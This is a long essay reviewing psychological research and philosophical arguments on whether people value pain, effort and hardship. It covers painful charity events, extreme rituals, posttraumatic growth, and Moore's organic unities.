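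Students offered more money for the run than for the picnic, but most seem to have had no taste for painful giving. When a separate group of 33 students considered both events, along with a 20-mile walk, 76% ranked the picnic above the run. In a second version, about the victims of Hurricane Katrina, students again offered more for the run, yet 68% of the 40 who saw both events chose the picnic. Someone who liked to combine giving with exertion should still want the run after hearing about the picnic, so inferring that taste from the donations alone would have been wrong for most of these students.

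Olivola and Shafir think that pain makes a gift more meaningful, but only while it seems necessary. In their example, someone spends an hour washing a sick friend's dishes by hand, then learns that she owns a dishwasher. The dishes are just as clean, but the effort now seems rather foolish. Similarly, people who judge the five-mile run alone (separate evaluation) may see the running as part of helping, while those who judge it beside the picnic (joint evaluation) can see that the victims would get help without it.

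The reversal is less clear than it looks, because the two groups answered different questions. Students who saw one event said how much they would give, while students who saw both said which they would rather attend. Since a dollar was enough to get in, a $24 donation doesn't mean that the student valued the run at $24. Of the students who saw only the picnic, 86% would have gone, compared with 76% of those who saw only the run. In the Katrina version, the figures were 89% and 78%. Each gap could be due to chance, but Olivola and Shafir found a gap in the same direction in their later fundraising scenarios. Perhaps people always preferred the picnic but thought that a run called for a larger donation. Asking people who saw both events how much they would give at each would have helped to settle this.

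### Cold water for real money

Because imagining a run doesn't hurt, Olivola and Shafir also did an experiment with real pain. Thirty-six students each received $5 and privately decided how much to put into a shared pool. The researchers doubled the pool and divided it equally among the three to five players in each group. In a group of four, each dollar contributed gives every player 50 cents, so the group gains a dollar but the contributor loses 50 cents.

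Half the students had to hold both hands in water at 10°C for a minute if they contributed any money. They could have avoided the water by keeping their $5, but all 18 students in this group contributed. They gave $4.17 on average, compared with $3.18 among students who could give without pain, and 67% gave the full $5, compared with 28%. They expected no more generosity from the other players than the painless group did, which counts against the idea that they took the cold water as a sign that other people thought the pool was worth suffering for.

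The sample was small, with eighteen people per group, and the difference was only just statistically significant. The students' choices also weren't fully private. An experimenter timed the minute in the water and would have known that anyone who kept all her money was avoiding the water. Not wanting to look timid could explain why everyone gave something, but not why so many gave everything, since 25 cents would have been enough.

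### Meaning, hunger and distance

The table shows the average contribution in each of Olivola and Shafir's comparisons, again counting people who declined as giving nothing.

| Cause | Painful option | Easy option | Given, painful | Given, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami victims | 5-mile run | Picnic | $23.87 | $13.88 |
| Hurricane Katrina victims | 5-mile run | Picnic | $26.33 | $16.59 |
| Shared pool (real money) | Hands in cold water | No cold water | $4.17 | $3.18 |
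| Victims of war and genocide | 5-mile run | Picnic | £17.95 | £5.74 |
| Starving children | 30-hour fast | Picnic | $24.99 | $12.93 |
| A new public park | 30-hour fast | Picnic | $8.36 | $14.73 |

In the scenario about war and genocide, 357 British adults also rated how meaningful taking part would be, from 1 to 10. The run averaged 6.46 and the picnic 5.93. People who gave higher ratings offered more money, but accounting for the ratings reduced the effect of the run on donations by only about a sixth. So most of the effect must come from something else, or from meaning that the ratings didn't capture. Deciding to be generous may also have made people find the event more meaningful.

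In a survey of shoppers at a mall, a fast brought in more than a picnic when the cause was starving children, but less when it was a park. In another study, which compared a run with a picnic, the run's advantage shrank for a park but did not reverse. Olivola and Shafir suggest that going hungry may help donors feel closer to hungry people. Holding a picnic to raise money for starving children may also seem in bad taste. Only the cold-water experiment had a neutral alternative, so in the others we can't tell how much the painful event raised donations and how much the picnic lowered them.

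Olivola and Shafir asked 100 students about charity runs of between 1 and 20 miles, and donations did not rise with distance (the correlation was −0.10), as they might if people give more because they expect to suffer. Another group of students wanted more money to run further (0.59), so they did see longer runs as worse. Olivola and Shafir conclude that the presence of pain affects donations but the amount doesn't. Pain could equally have little to do with it, since a mile is not much of an ordeal for most students. They may just think of charity runs as events where people give generously. If so, the main evidence that pain itself makes people give more comes from 36 students in the cold-water study, where there is no such custom.

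Olivola and Shafir excluded seven very large donations from the tsunami experiment. They note that including these donations makes the difference larger but no longer statistically significant. They also excluded 20 shoppers, about one in nine of those who had given usable answers, for the same reason.

The effect still needs an independent test. Yim Tung Cheng and Gilad Feldman have planned one, and Rahal (2024) announced in April, in *More pain, more prosocial?*, that their plan had passed review. According to a review published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, which assesses such plans before the results are known, the plan covers the experiments on distance, meaning and type of cause, so it won't test the reversal or the cold water. No finished paper seems to have reported the results yet.

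### Sharing pain with strangers

People often suffer for a cause alongside others, whose company may matter as much as the cause. In *Pain as Social Glue*, Bastian, Jetten and Ferris (2014) had small groups of students do painful or painless tasks together. The Association for Psychological Science's *Shared Pain Brings People Together* describes the first experiment, in which 54 students felt for metal balls in a bucket of water and put them in a container. Some used painfully cold water and then did a painful wall squat, while others used room-temperature water and then balanced on one leg. Those who had done the painful tasks felt more loyal to their group and more a part of it, although their mood was no better or worse.

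In a second experiment, students who had been through similar tasks played a game in which each chose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned the most if they all chose 7, but if their choices differed, those with lower numbers earned more. The students who had been in pain chose higher numbers. Bastian and colleagues call this cooperation, but it may only be trust, because a selfish player who expects everyone else to choose 7 would also choose 7. In a third experiment, eating a very hot chilli together had a similar effect.

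The evidence since then is mixed. In a study also called *Pain as Social Glue*, Prochazka and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 153 Czech and 158 Slovak students and found no relevant effect on cooperation. The original had only 62 participants, in groups of two to six. The replication used groups of three and kept single-sex groups equally common in both conditions.

The replication database FORRT also lists a successful replication, by Qi and colleagues in 2020. They added students who did the tasks alone, and found that pain increased cooperation only when students went through it together. Students who had shared pain chose 5.18 on average, and those who had shared painless tasks chose 3.90. Among students who had been alone, pain made no significant difference, and those in pain chose 3.85 on average. However, the students learned their group's lowest number after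 every round, so one cautious player could lead the others to choose lower numbers. With only about eight groups in each condition, a few such players could change the result. The Czech and Slovak studies each had about 50 groups, so they are better evidence.

### Hooks, skewers and donations

At the festival of Thaipusam, Tamil Hindus in Mauritius perform a ritual called the Kavadi, which involves pain that no ethics committee would let researchers inflict. They pierce their skin, including their cheeks, with hooks, needles, skewers and rods, and carry or drag decorated altars, often weighing more than 50 kg, to a temple of the god Murugan. The procession lasts for hours.

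*Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (Xygalatas et al., 2013) compared men who performed the Kavadi, men who accompanied them and men who only took part in a collective prayer. ScienceNordic's *Extreme rituals enhance social cohesion* reports that the researchers gave each of the 86 men about two days' wages and let them donate any of it anonymously to the temple. The performers gave more than the men who had only prayed, but the men who had accompanied the performers gave the most. *Painful and extreme rituals enhance social cohesion and charity* (Dolan, 2013) reports that higher levels of pain were also associated with larger donations, after the researchers accounted for age, religiosity and how often the men went to the temple.

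These men chose their rituals, and generous or devoted men may be more likely to choose the Kavadi. If suffering makes people generous, it is also surprising that the observers gave more than the performers. One of the researchers suggests that the ritual may have moved the observers to sympathy. But Patheos' *Extreme rituals promote prosociality* notes that the observers were often relatives of the performers and had performed the ritual themselves, so they were hardly neutral. The performers may also have felt that they had already contributed. PsyPost's *New psychology research sheds light on how social hierarchies influence extreme collective rituals* reports that, in interviews for a later study, most performers said they spent 3,000 to 5,000 rupees on preparing their altars.

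Some evidence suggests that spectators share the ordeal physically. Xygalatas and his colleagues fitted heart monitors to people at a fire-walk in San Pedro Manrique, a village in Spain. The heart rates of the walkers and of spectators with close ties to them rose and fell together, while those of unconnected visitors did not. UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals* explains that the researchers chose this ceremony because people cross the coals one at a time. The matching heart rates therefore can't be explained by moving in step, which is known to bring people closer.

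Victoria University of Wellington's *Witnessing ritual pain exhausting for loved ones* reports that fire-walkers in Mauritius were happier and less tired after the ritual, while the friends and relatives who accompanied them were not. Some of the walkers' happiness was presumably relief.

### Pain as proof of commitment

A group whose members help one another is vulnerable to people who take the help and give nothing back. Costly signalling theory is one explanation of how painful rituals might help. A man who isn't devoted to Murugan can claim to be, but he probably won't put a rod through his cheeks to prove it, so other people can trust those who do.

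Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, point out a flaw in this argument. A freeloader could put up with one bad day and then enjoy years of other people's trust, so the ritual must be more worthwhile for sincere members. Either it is less of a burden to them, or they expect to gain something that a freeloader doesn't believe in, such as a miraculous cure.

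Kundtová Klocová and colleagues asked 369 Mauritians to imagine taking part in the Kavadi or going on a hike with a heavy backpack. Tamils, whose communities perform the ritual, expected it to involve less pain and effort than Christians did, but more time and money. They also expected greater benefits. The researchers conclude that the benefits matter most. The lower estimates of pain are hard to interpret because performers are not supposed to show pain, so Tamils may have been reluctant to say that the ritual hurts.

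Many devotees make a vow to Murugan when they need his help, or take part to thank him for help they have received. The pain seems to be a means to an end, or something they give in return. They may also feel that the ritual works. *Effects of extreme ritual practices on psychophysiological well-being* found no harm to performers' physical health, and those who took part more intensely reported greater improvements in how healthy they felt.

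Signalling also fits a difference between rich and poor performers. PsyPost reports that richer men carried larger altars, while poorer men showed their commitment with more piercings. An elaborate altar can cost up to 40,000 rupees, which a poor man can't afford, but piercing is no more painful for him than for a rich man. The men need not be thinking about signals, though. When Xygalatas asks people why they walk on fire or pierce themselves, the most common answer is that they have always done it.

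### Praise for effort that achieves nothing

Effort works as a signal only if other people respond to it, and people seem to admire effort even when it is useless. In *The Moralization of Effort*, Celniker, Gregory and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies with 5,502 people, about paid work, personal fitness and charity fundraising. Participants judged harder workers to be more moral and tended to give them more money, even when the extra effort produced nothing. The researchers found similar results in South Korea and France.

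An earlier thesis, *The Valorization of Effort*, used the same basic method. Participants read about two workers who got the same amount done, and judged the one who tried harder to be more moral. In real life, effort is often good evidence of character, because someone who works hard at a dull job probably cares about doing it properly. People may apply that assumption even to stories in which the effort doesn't change how much gets done.

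*Is it Worth the Hustle?* repeated one of Celniker's studies in Germany and Mexico and again found that people saw those who exert more effort as more moral. The results on deserved pay were less straightforward. Celniker, who reviewed the replication, called them "a little perplexing" in comments published with *Are people who exert more effort in a task seen as more moral?* by Peer Community in Registered Reports.

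Another replication, *See me, judge me, pay me*, looked at both paid work and care. People again judged hard workers to be more moral, but the results for carers were mixed, perhaps because caring for someone seems good even when it takes little effort. Effort did not affect the pay people suggested. People were also happier to be assigned the low-effort person as a partner. They may have thought that someone who does the same job with less effort is more capable. But this finding is a problem for the idea that people admire effort because it helps them choose good partners.

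## Meaning drawn from hardship

In one of Olivola and Shafir's experiments, people who found a charity event more meaningful offered it more money. People also report finding meaning in hardships they didn't choose, such as illness or bereavement. A woman who says that cancer gave her life meaning may be grateful for who she has become without being glad that she had cancer or willing to have it again.

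### Happy lives and meaningful lives

Psychologists usually measure happiness and meaning by asking people about each. In *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013) had a national sample of 397 adults rate statements such as "In general I consider myself happy" and "In general I consider my life to be meaningful" from 1 to 7, without defining either word. Ratings of happiness and meaning correlated at 0.63 in one survey and 0.70 in another, so happier people tended to find their lives more meaningful.

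Baumeister and colleagues used partial correlations to see where happiness and meaning differ. These estimate how a factor such as stress would correlate with happiness among people who found their lives equally meaningful, and with meaning among people who were equally happy.

| What people reported | Correlation with happiness, at equal meaning | Correlation with meaning, at equal happiness |
|---|---|---|
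| Stress | −0.47 | 0.18 |
| Number of negative events in their lives | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Number of positive events in their lives | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Reflecting on past struggles | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Time spent worrying | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| Seeing life as a struggle | −0.43 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Share of time spent feeling bad | −0.59 | 0.04 (not significant) |

The table seems to show that people under more stress have more meaningful lives, but that is only true once happiness is held constant. The formula for a partial correlation, with S for stress, M for meaning and H for happiness, is:

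Correlation of S and M at equal H = [r(S,M) − r(S,H) × r(H,M)] / √[(1 − r(S,H)²) × (1 − r(H,M)²)]

Each r is an ordinary correlation. For stress, the paper gives only the partial correlations, but the ordinary ones can be calculated from them. If happiness and meaning correlate at 0.63, stress must correlate with happiness at about −0.47 and with meaning at about −0.17. Putting these into the formula gives (−0.17 + 0.296) / 0.686, or 0.18, as in the table. So people in the survey who were more stressed found their lives slightly less meaningful, as did people who had been through more negative events (a correlation of about −0.09).

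Someone who is under great stress and yet as happy as a relaxed person probably has something good in her life that makes up for it, such as small children or a job she loves. That may be where the meaning comes from, which would explain the positive figure in the table. Baumeister and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that worry and stress often come from involvement in things that matter to people. Among the parents in the sample, those who spent more time looking after children found their lives more meaningful (0.21) but were no happier.

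They also suggest that people cope with misfortune by finding meaning in it. They write that 3% of having a meaningful life was "due to" bad events, but this figure is a correlation of 0.18, squared, which can't show what caused what. The same calculation gives about 18% for good events. If feeling bad itself made life meaningful, then among equally happy people, those who felt bad more often should have reported more meaning, but they reported only slightly more.

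Baumeister and colleagues call their results tentative because they calculated so many correlations that some would look significant by chance. They also left out a few correlations that made little sense to them. The Psychologist adds that the findings are specific to North America and depend on what each person took "happiness" and "meaningfulness" to mean.

### Poor countries and extreme events

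In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014), Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener analyzed Gallup World Poll data from 132 nations. They found that people in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to find their lives meaningful. This was partly because people in poor countries were more religious, an explanation that held up after Oishi and Diener accounted for education, birth rates and individualism.

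People in poorer countries find more meaning in life on average, but this doesn't show that poverty makes a person's life more meaningful. Oishi says in Psychologie Aktuell's *Residents of poorer nations find greater meaning in life* that Americans who are more satisfied with their lives also find them more meaningful, the opposite of the pattern across countries. A poor country could have a high average because most of its people are religious and have large families, even if its poorest citizens find the least meaning. According to Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, Oishi and Diener think religion helps people construct meaning out of extreme hardship. If so, the meaning comes from religion rather than from the hardship itself.

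Murphy and Bastian (2020), in *Emotionally extreme life experiences are more meaningful*, report three studies in which extremely painful and extremely pleasant events were both more meaningful than milder ones. They describe the relationship as quadratic, so a graph of meaning against pleasantness is U-shaped. For example, a bereavement and a wedding would both tend to be more meaningful than a mild disappointment.

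This evidence suggests that pain isn't necessary for meaning, since very happy events can be just as meaningful. Murphy and Bastian attribute part of the effect to features that extreme events share, whether pleasant or painful. It is also hard to tell whether the pain causes the meaning or the meaning causes the pain. A father's death hurts so much because he mattered, so the meaning may come first. Most unpleasant experiences are also not extreme. Scientific American's *Emotionally Extreme Experiences, Not Just “Positive” or “Negative” Experiences, Are More Meaningful* describes evidence that people tend to find more meaning in their lives on days when they feel positive emotions.

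### Does effort make a task meaningful?

People can also find effortful activities meaningful even when they enjoy them less than easy ones. Campbell, Depow and colleagues ran five studies with 2,569 people for *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life* (2025). In one of them, 1,145 people rated effortful leisure activities as more meaningful but less enjoyable than easy ones.

A link between effort and meaning could arise simply because people put more effort into things they already care about. To show that effort adds meaning, researchers have to control how hard people work. Aidan Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht did this in a series of experiments published in 2025 and concluded that effort does increase meaning. But there may be a limit. In *Why a work challenge is a good thing*, Campbell, Chung and Inzlicht describe preliminary research in which people found more meaning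 in more challenging tasks only "up to a certain point". This resembles the curves that Marcowski and colleagues fitted for some of their stair climbers, for whom effort first added value and then reduced it.

If effort does increase meaning, there are several possible reasons. A hard task demands more attention than an easy one, and that attention may make it feel more meaningful. Tam (2025), in *Meaning and attention intertwined*, found that paying attention made things feel more meaningful, but only when there was some meaning to find. People may also call a hard task meaningful to justify having worked at it, as the women in the severe initiation may have done with the dull discussion. Or they may have learned that hard work is usually for something important, and apply this rule even to a task invented for an experiment.

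People differ in how much meaning they find in effort. *Meaningfulness of Effort* describes five studies with 3,323 students, other adults and military veterans, and treats the tendency to find effort meaningful as a stable trait. The trait is part of conscientiousness and is closely related to industriousness. Industrious people may work hard because they find it meaningful, or they may find it meaningful because their hard work has usually brought good results.

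A high rating for meaning also doesn't show that someone wants to do the task again. If she finds a hard puzzle more meaningful but less enjoyable than an easy one, her next choice depends on how much she values meaning and enjoyment. Researchers could see which she prefers by letting her try both puzzles and then choose one to do again, for the same pay.

### How questionnaires measure growth

Post-traumatic growth is positive psychological change that people report after a severe adverse event. Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun introduced the term in the 1990s, along with the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, the questionnaire most researchers still use. *Posttraumatic Growth Inventory*, a study of how the questionnaire's items group together, divides the 21 items into five areas: relating to others (7 items), new possibilities (5), personal strength (4), appreciation of life (3) and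 spiritual change (2). People rate how much they experienced each change as a result of their crisis, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (to a very great degree), so the total ranges from 0 to 105. A typical item is "I have more compassion for others".

Wu (2019), in *The prevalence of moderate-to-high posttraumatic growth*, combined earlier studies and found that 52.58% of people who had been through a traumatic event reported moderate or high posttraumatic growth.

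The questions are harder to answer than they look. Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018) set out the steps in *Does Growth Require Suffering?*, following an earlier analysis. Someone who says that cancer brought her closer to her family has to judge how close they are now, remember how close they were before, compare the two, and decide how much of the difference was due to the cancer rather than to everything else that happened in those years.

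The inventory also has no way to record a change for the worse. A man whose marriage broke down after an accident would answer 0 for closer relationships, the same as a man whose marriage hadn't changed. So average scores can only show growth or no growth, even in a group whose lives have mostly got worse. Park and Sinnott (2018), in *Testing the Validity of Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth in Young Adult Cancer Survivors*, tried several questionnaires on 83 young survivors, and those that allowed for negative change seemed to capture more of the change people perceived.

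### Comparing reported growth with measured change

A better method is to measure people before and after something bad happens. Patricia Frazier and her colleagues did this in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* (2009). They gave undergraduates questionnaires about the areas of life the inventory covers, and repeated them two months later. The 122 students who went through a traumatic event in between also filled in the inventory, so the researchers could compare how much these students thought they had grown with how much their questionnaire answers had changed.

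The growth students reported was mostly unrelated to the measured change in their answers over the study. Mangelsdorf and colleagues note that the two matched only for spirituality. Students who reported more growth had also become more distressed since the start of the study, while those whose answers had improved had become less distressed. Reported growth was associated with a habit of looking for the positive side of bad events, but measured growth was not.

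Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, repeated the study over a semester with 64 students who had been through a trauma, and got much the same result. They also added a question at the end of the semester, asking students how they had been doing at the beginning, without mentioning any trauma. The answers correlated at 0.59 with what the students had said at the time, so they remembered their earlier lives fairly well. They seem to have gone wrong mainly when asked what the trauma had done for them.

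Boals and colleagues also found that the students' general sense of having changed correlated with their measured change. This is less impressive, because the researchers calculated both by subtracting an earlier score from the same final score. Two differences that share a number tend to correlate even if people's memories are poor.

Two months or a semester may be too short for growth to happen, but longer studies haven't supported the questionnaire much better. *Changing for Better or Worse?* describes research on soldiers tested before they went to Iraq and again five and 15 months after. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trauma of War, Illusion of Growth*, those who reported more growth at five months had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress at 15 months, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier symptoms and how stressful their deployment had been.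 This doesn't prove that believing in growth is harmful, because soldiers who are struggling may have the most need to believe that something good came of the war.

*Does Perceived Posttraumatic Growth Predict Observed Changes* (Gangel, Kemmerly and colleagues, 2024) found that people who thought they had grown after a major negative event were no more likely to improve afterwards. The study followed 804 middle-aged adults who had been through such an event in the past year. Over six months, they filled in the growth inventory three times, described their current lives, and answered short questions twice a day for three weeks at a time.

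Some evidence suggests that the growth is real. In *Investigating the veracity of self-reported post-traumatic growth*, Blackie, Jayawickreme and colleagues (2015) asked people who knew the survivors, and they could see that the survivors had changed and in what ways. However, a survivor who often says that illness taught her patience may have persuaded her sister of it too. Boals and colleagues also mention one study by Iimura and Taku in which reported growth matched measured change.

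Researchers still disagree about whether the growth people report after trauma is real. At a 2022 conference, some called findings of growth "largely illusory", according to Science News' *The idea that many people grow following trauma may be a myth*. *Posttraumatic Growth as a Pathway to Wellness for Individuals and Organizations* (2025), written by supporters, presents the inventory's five areas as outcomes of trauma. *Guilt, shame, and fear in relation to posttraumatic growth* (2026) is more cautious and says that a high score does not necessarily mean lasting change. Gendre, Soubelet and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Posttraumatic Growth Following Lifetime Trauma*, looked for groups of people whose reported growth and stress symptoms followed different paths over a year. This is a sensible way to find a minority who benefit, but it relies on self-reports, so it can't show whether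 the growth is real.

### Growth after good events

If suffering is what makes people grow, they should grow more after bad events than after good ones. Mangelsdorf and colleagues combined 122 studies, covering 98,436 people, that took measurements at least twice and did not ask participants to judge their own growth. The researchers distinguish growth from recovery. A father who withdraws from his friends after his child dies and later returns to them has recovered. He has grown only if those friendships end up better than they were before.

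In studies that began before the event, self-esteem, relationships and mastery (the sense of being able to manage one's life) tended to improve over time after both good and bad events. Relationships usually got worse before they got better, even after positive events, where the initial decline was mostly due to the strain of having a baby on couples' marriages. Overall, bad events did not have a stronger effect than good ones.

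The 22 studies that measured meaning in life found no significant increase after traumatic events. Only one of them looked at a positive event, getting a job, so they can't show whether good events increase meaning more. Spirituality didn't clearly increase either.

A small minority of people could have grown without moving the average much. But Mangelsdorf and colleagues point out that between 58% and 83% of people in an earlier review reported growth, and that a change in that many people should show up in the average. If 70% of people gained 0.3 standard deviations in meaning, the other 30% would have to lose 0.7, a large drop, for the average to stay at zero.

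Even the improvements in self-esteem and relationships may not have been caused by the events, since people often change as they get older. Only 25 of the 122 studies had a comparison group that did not go through the event. On average, people who had been through a negative event changed by 0.03 standard deviations less than people who had not. Individual results ranged from 0.48 less to 0.52 more. Of the 30 comparisons with a significance test, 23 showed no significant difference.

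In two studies, maltreated children's social behaviour improved more over several years than that of other children. Mangelsdorf and colleagues count this as support for growth, but both studies began after the maltreatment, and in one of them the maltreated children were still worse off four years later. They may just have been catching up, which the researchers' own definition classes as recovery rather than growth.

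Patients with serious illnesses don't always improve either. *Retrospective and prospective measures of post-traumatic growth reflect different processes* followed recipients of donor stem-cell transplants. Their answers in the first week after the transplant and five months later suggested more decline than growth. Five months is early in such a recovery, though, and the patients were already very ill when the study began.

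### A little adversity or none

Hardship might help people in small amounts and harm them in large ones. Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Cohen Silver made the best-known case for this in *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010). They surveyed 2,398 Americans over several years, asking about a long list of adverse events, including bereavement, violence and serious illness. People who had been through some adversity reported less distress and more satisfaction with life than people who had been through either a lot or none.

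People who report no adversity are unusual, and they may differ from others in ways that have little to do with toughness. Some may have avoided losing a close friend or nursing a sick husband only because they were never close to anyone, and loneliness alone could make them less satisfied. Others may have forgotten events that a more contented person would mention.

In 2013, Seery and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in the laboratory, where people who had experienced a moderate number of adverse events responded less negatively to pain than people who had experienced none or many. This makes it less likely that the original result only reflected how people describe their lives, but it doesn't show that adversity caused the difference, because researchers can't randomly assign people to events such as bereavement. In contrast, the Adverse Childhood Experiences study, published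 in 1998, found that the risk of many adult health problems rose steadily with the number of kinds of abuse and family trouble people had experienced as children. These harms were mostly severe or lasting, so the finding doesn't rule out a benefit from milder setbacks. The comparison groups in Mangelsdorf and colleagues' review also weaken the case for a benefit, since a single major event made little difference on average in either direction.

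### Glad of the change, glad of the event, willing to choose it

Even if all the reported growth were real, it would still be unclear how survivors felt about what had happened to them. The rabbi Harold Kushner wrote in *When Bad Things Happen to Good People* (1981) that the life and death of his son Aaron had made him a more sensitive person and a better pastor, but that he would immediately give up all those gains if he could have his son back. He would presumably score high on the growth inventory, but that score would not mean he was glad his son had died.

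Kushner valued what he had become without being glad of the event. Other people are glad that their hardship happened, but wouldn't have chosen it. Suppose a woman has leukaemia at 20, marries a man she met on the ward, and has a daughter. At 40 she might be glad, on the whole, that she fell ill, because otherwise her daughter would not exist. Given the choice at 20, she would have refused the illness, with its pain and serious risk of death, and she may still think that refusing would have been right.

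A third person might be willing to choose the hardship in advance, as a marathon runner does. Only this attitude could lead someone to seek out hardship, and studies of growth provide little evidence about it. The inventory measures whether people report having changed, and Baumeister and colleagues asked people whether their lives were meaningful, but neither covers whether people would undo what happened.

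Much popular advice overlooks the difference between finding meaning in a hardship and valuing the hardship itself. Medical Xpress (2019) describes how Kathleen Vohs and her colleagues studied interviews with parents whose young children had recently died, to see whether negative experiences could provide meaning. It quotes Vohs as saying that trying to live without troubles "could actually make for a less meaningful life". That may be true of ordinary difficulties, but bereaved parents who find some meaning in their loss would still have done almost anything to prevent it. The Psychologist reports a similar worry from the researchers Owenz and Fowers, that uncertain findings on growth have led too quickly to interventions and self-help books.

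It would help to ask people whether they would undo the event, but their answers would need careful interpretation. The woman who had leukaemia might refuse because she would then never have had her daughter, and that wouldn't show whether the suffering had any value. Researchers could ask instead whether she would have wanted to meet her husband and have her daughter without the illness. If she would, she values what followed the illness but would rather have avoided the illness itself. If she would still want the illness, they could ask what it added.

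Surveys of growth after hardship can leave out people who died or were too ill or unwilling to answer. Suppose 100 people get a serious illness, 30 die, and 20 are too ill or unwilling to answer questions. If 52% of the remaining 50 report growth, as in Wu's review, that is 26 of the original 100. The survivors may be right about their own lives, but someone deciding whether the illness would be worth having needs to count all 100. In the study of soldiers, only 69% of the original group took part at 15 months.

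In Boals and colleagues' study, the students who didn't return had been slightly less distressed at the start than those who did, so people who drop out aren't always the worst off. But people who have died are always missing from the results, and this matters because most research on meaning after major events comes from people with illnesses such as cancer, heart disease and HIV. A survivor who says she would go through it all again knows that she lived, which she could not have known when she fell ill.

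## Whether suffering itself is what people value

Someone who valued suffering for itself would choose a painful route over a painless one even if both gave her the same meaning, achievement and other things she wanted. Swenson (2009), in *Pain's Evils*, imagines a version of this test. Kyle and Kylie lift weights together, and both take a drug that removes the burn in their muscles without affecting their performance or their sense of how hard they are working. Kyle is delighted, but Kylie enjoys her workout less and wouldn't take the drug again.

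Kylie's answer doesn't show that she values suffering, because the drug took away something she enjoyed. A stricter test would give her an equally enjoyable painless sensation in its place. The table applies this test to a marathon runner, who could have any of six reasons for signing up again.

| Why she runs | Would she take a painless race that gave her everything else? | Evidence from similar cases |
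|---|---|---|
| The pain is a means to something | Yes | Most students who saw both a charity run and a picnic preferred the picnic. |
| She enjoys the sensation | Yes, if she got a painless sensation she liked as much | Many chilli eaters' favourite strength is just below the one they find unpleasant. |
| She enjoys the relief | Yes, if she got the same relief | Volunteers rated moderate heat as pleasant when the alternative was intense heat. |
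| The pain is part of a whole she values | Perhaps no painless race could give her the same whole | People rated effortful leisure as more meaningful than easy leisure, though less enjoyable. |
| Her memory misleads her | Yes, if she remembered the last race accurately | Most people chose to repeat the longer of two cold-water trials, which had a gentler ending. |
| She values suffering for itself | No | Almost nobody in the Zurich study chose pain when the same money was on offer without it. |

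The Zurich choice comes closest to a direct test, since the two options differed only in the pain. But the pain was brief and occurred in a laboratory. Someone who thinks suffering is good when she deserves it, or when she offers it to God, would have had no reason to want it there.

### Enjoyed pain is not suffering

Some philosophers deny that a sensation can be a pain if the person likes it. Hare (1964), in *Pain and Evil*, quotes Gilbert Ryle's remark that pain is a sensation we "ordinarily dislike having". Kurt Baier objected to the word "ordinarily" because he thought we call a sensation a pain only if we dislike it.

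The disagreement matters less once we separate pain from suffering. The burn in Kylie's arms hurts, but she is having a good time and doesn't want it to stop, so she isn't suffering. The same sensation could make her suffer on another day. Swenson imagines her slipping on the way to the gym and slightly tearing a muscle. The tear feels exactly like the burn from lifting weights, but now she curses and complains. In another example, she is carrying a friend's couch up five flights of stairs and hates the burn until the third flight, when she realizes that this is just another form of weightlifting. Swenson concludes that a pain includes both the sensation and the person's reaction to it.

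He also thinks some of these pains are good in themselves. Even if he is right, the examples can't show that anyone values suffering, because each one depends on the person enjoying the pain.

Bradford (2020), in *The badness of pain*, considers what enjoyed pain means for the view that pain is bad because it feels unpleasant. She thinks that unpleasantness is bad because of how it feels, but that a person's attitude can defeat its badness. This differs from the response that unpleasantness is bad only if the person has a certain attitude to it. On Bradford's view, a toothache is bad even if the patient has no such attitude, but Kylie's attitude may stop the burn from being bad for her.

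### A bad part of a good whole

A climber may hate the cold and the headaches and still think the climb would be worth less without them. G. E. Moore's theory of organic unities allows for this. An organic unity is a whole whose value differs from the sum of its parts' values. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore (1903) distinguishes a part of such a whole from a means to it. We would lose nothing if we could get the same good result without the means, but removing a part would leave us with something other than the whole we valued.

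Moore insists that the part doesn't become any better by belonging to the whole. Two stones are two in number, but neither stone is two, and in the same way a good whole can have a part that isn't good. The total value is:

Value on the whole = value added by the combination + sum of the values of the parts

Suppose the pain of a climb is worth −4 to the climber, the view and the exercise are worth 3, and the combination of struggle and summit adds 10. The climb is worth 9 in total. A drug that removed the pain would also remove the 10, leaving only 3, so she should refuse it even though the pain itself is still worth −4. If the combination added only 3, the climb would be worth 2 with the pain and 3 without it, so she should take the drug.

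Moore saw no reason to think that a whole containing real suffering is ever good overall, though he thought adding pain can make a bad situation less bad. In his view, compassion is valuable partly because it involves awareness of something bad, but when the evil is real, it always outweighs the value of responding to it well. An audience can pity King Lear without anyone suffering as Lear does. Moore was not writing about sport, though, and a climber's headache is a much smaller evil than most of those he discusses.

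More recent philosophers have tried to explain what the struggle adds. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that climbing Everest is an achievement and reaching the top by helicopter is not. For a man with one arm, tying shoelaces can be an achievement. She argues that achievements are difficult by definition, and that difficult activity is good in itself because it exercises the will, which she regards as a characteristic human capacity, like reason. This seems to imply that people should wash their clothes with a washboard. Bradford replies that people already bake bread and brew beer when they could easily get better bread and beer elsewhere, and that most of us have more valuable achievements to pursue than laundry.

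Critics have doubted that effort matters as much as Bradford claims. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a virtuoso who plays an almost impossible violin piece, presumably without much effort. Hirji (2019), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, argues that an achievement can come from exercising any of a range of human capacities, and that Bradford focuses too narrowly on the will.

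If Bradford is right, difficulty is valuable, but a difficult task need not involve suffering. Pain can still make a task more difficult. A runner who takes a perfect painkiller at kilometre 25 no longer needs willpower to ignore the pain in her legs, so her run is arguably easier, even if she finishes in the same time. She might refuse the painkiller for this reason. If so, she should be just as satisfied to take it and run a steeper course that requires as much willpower.

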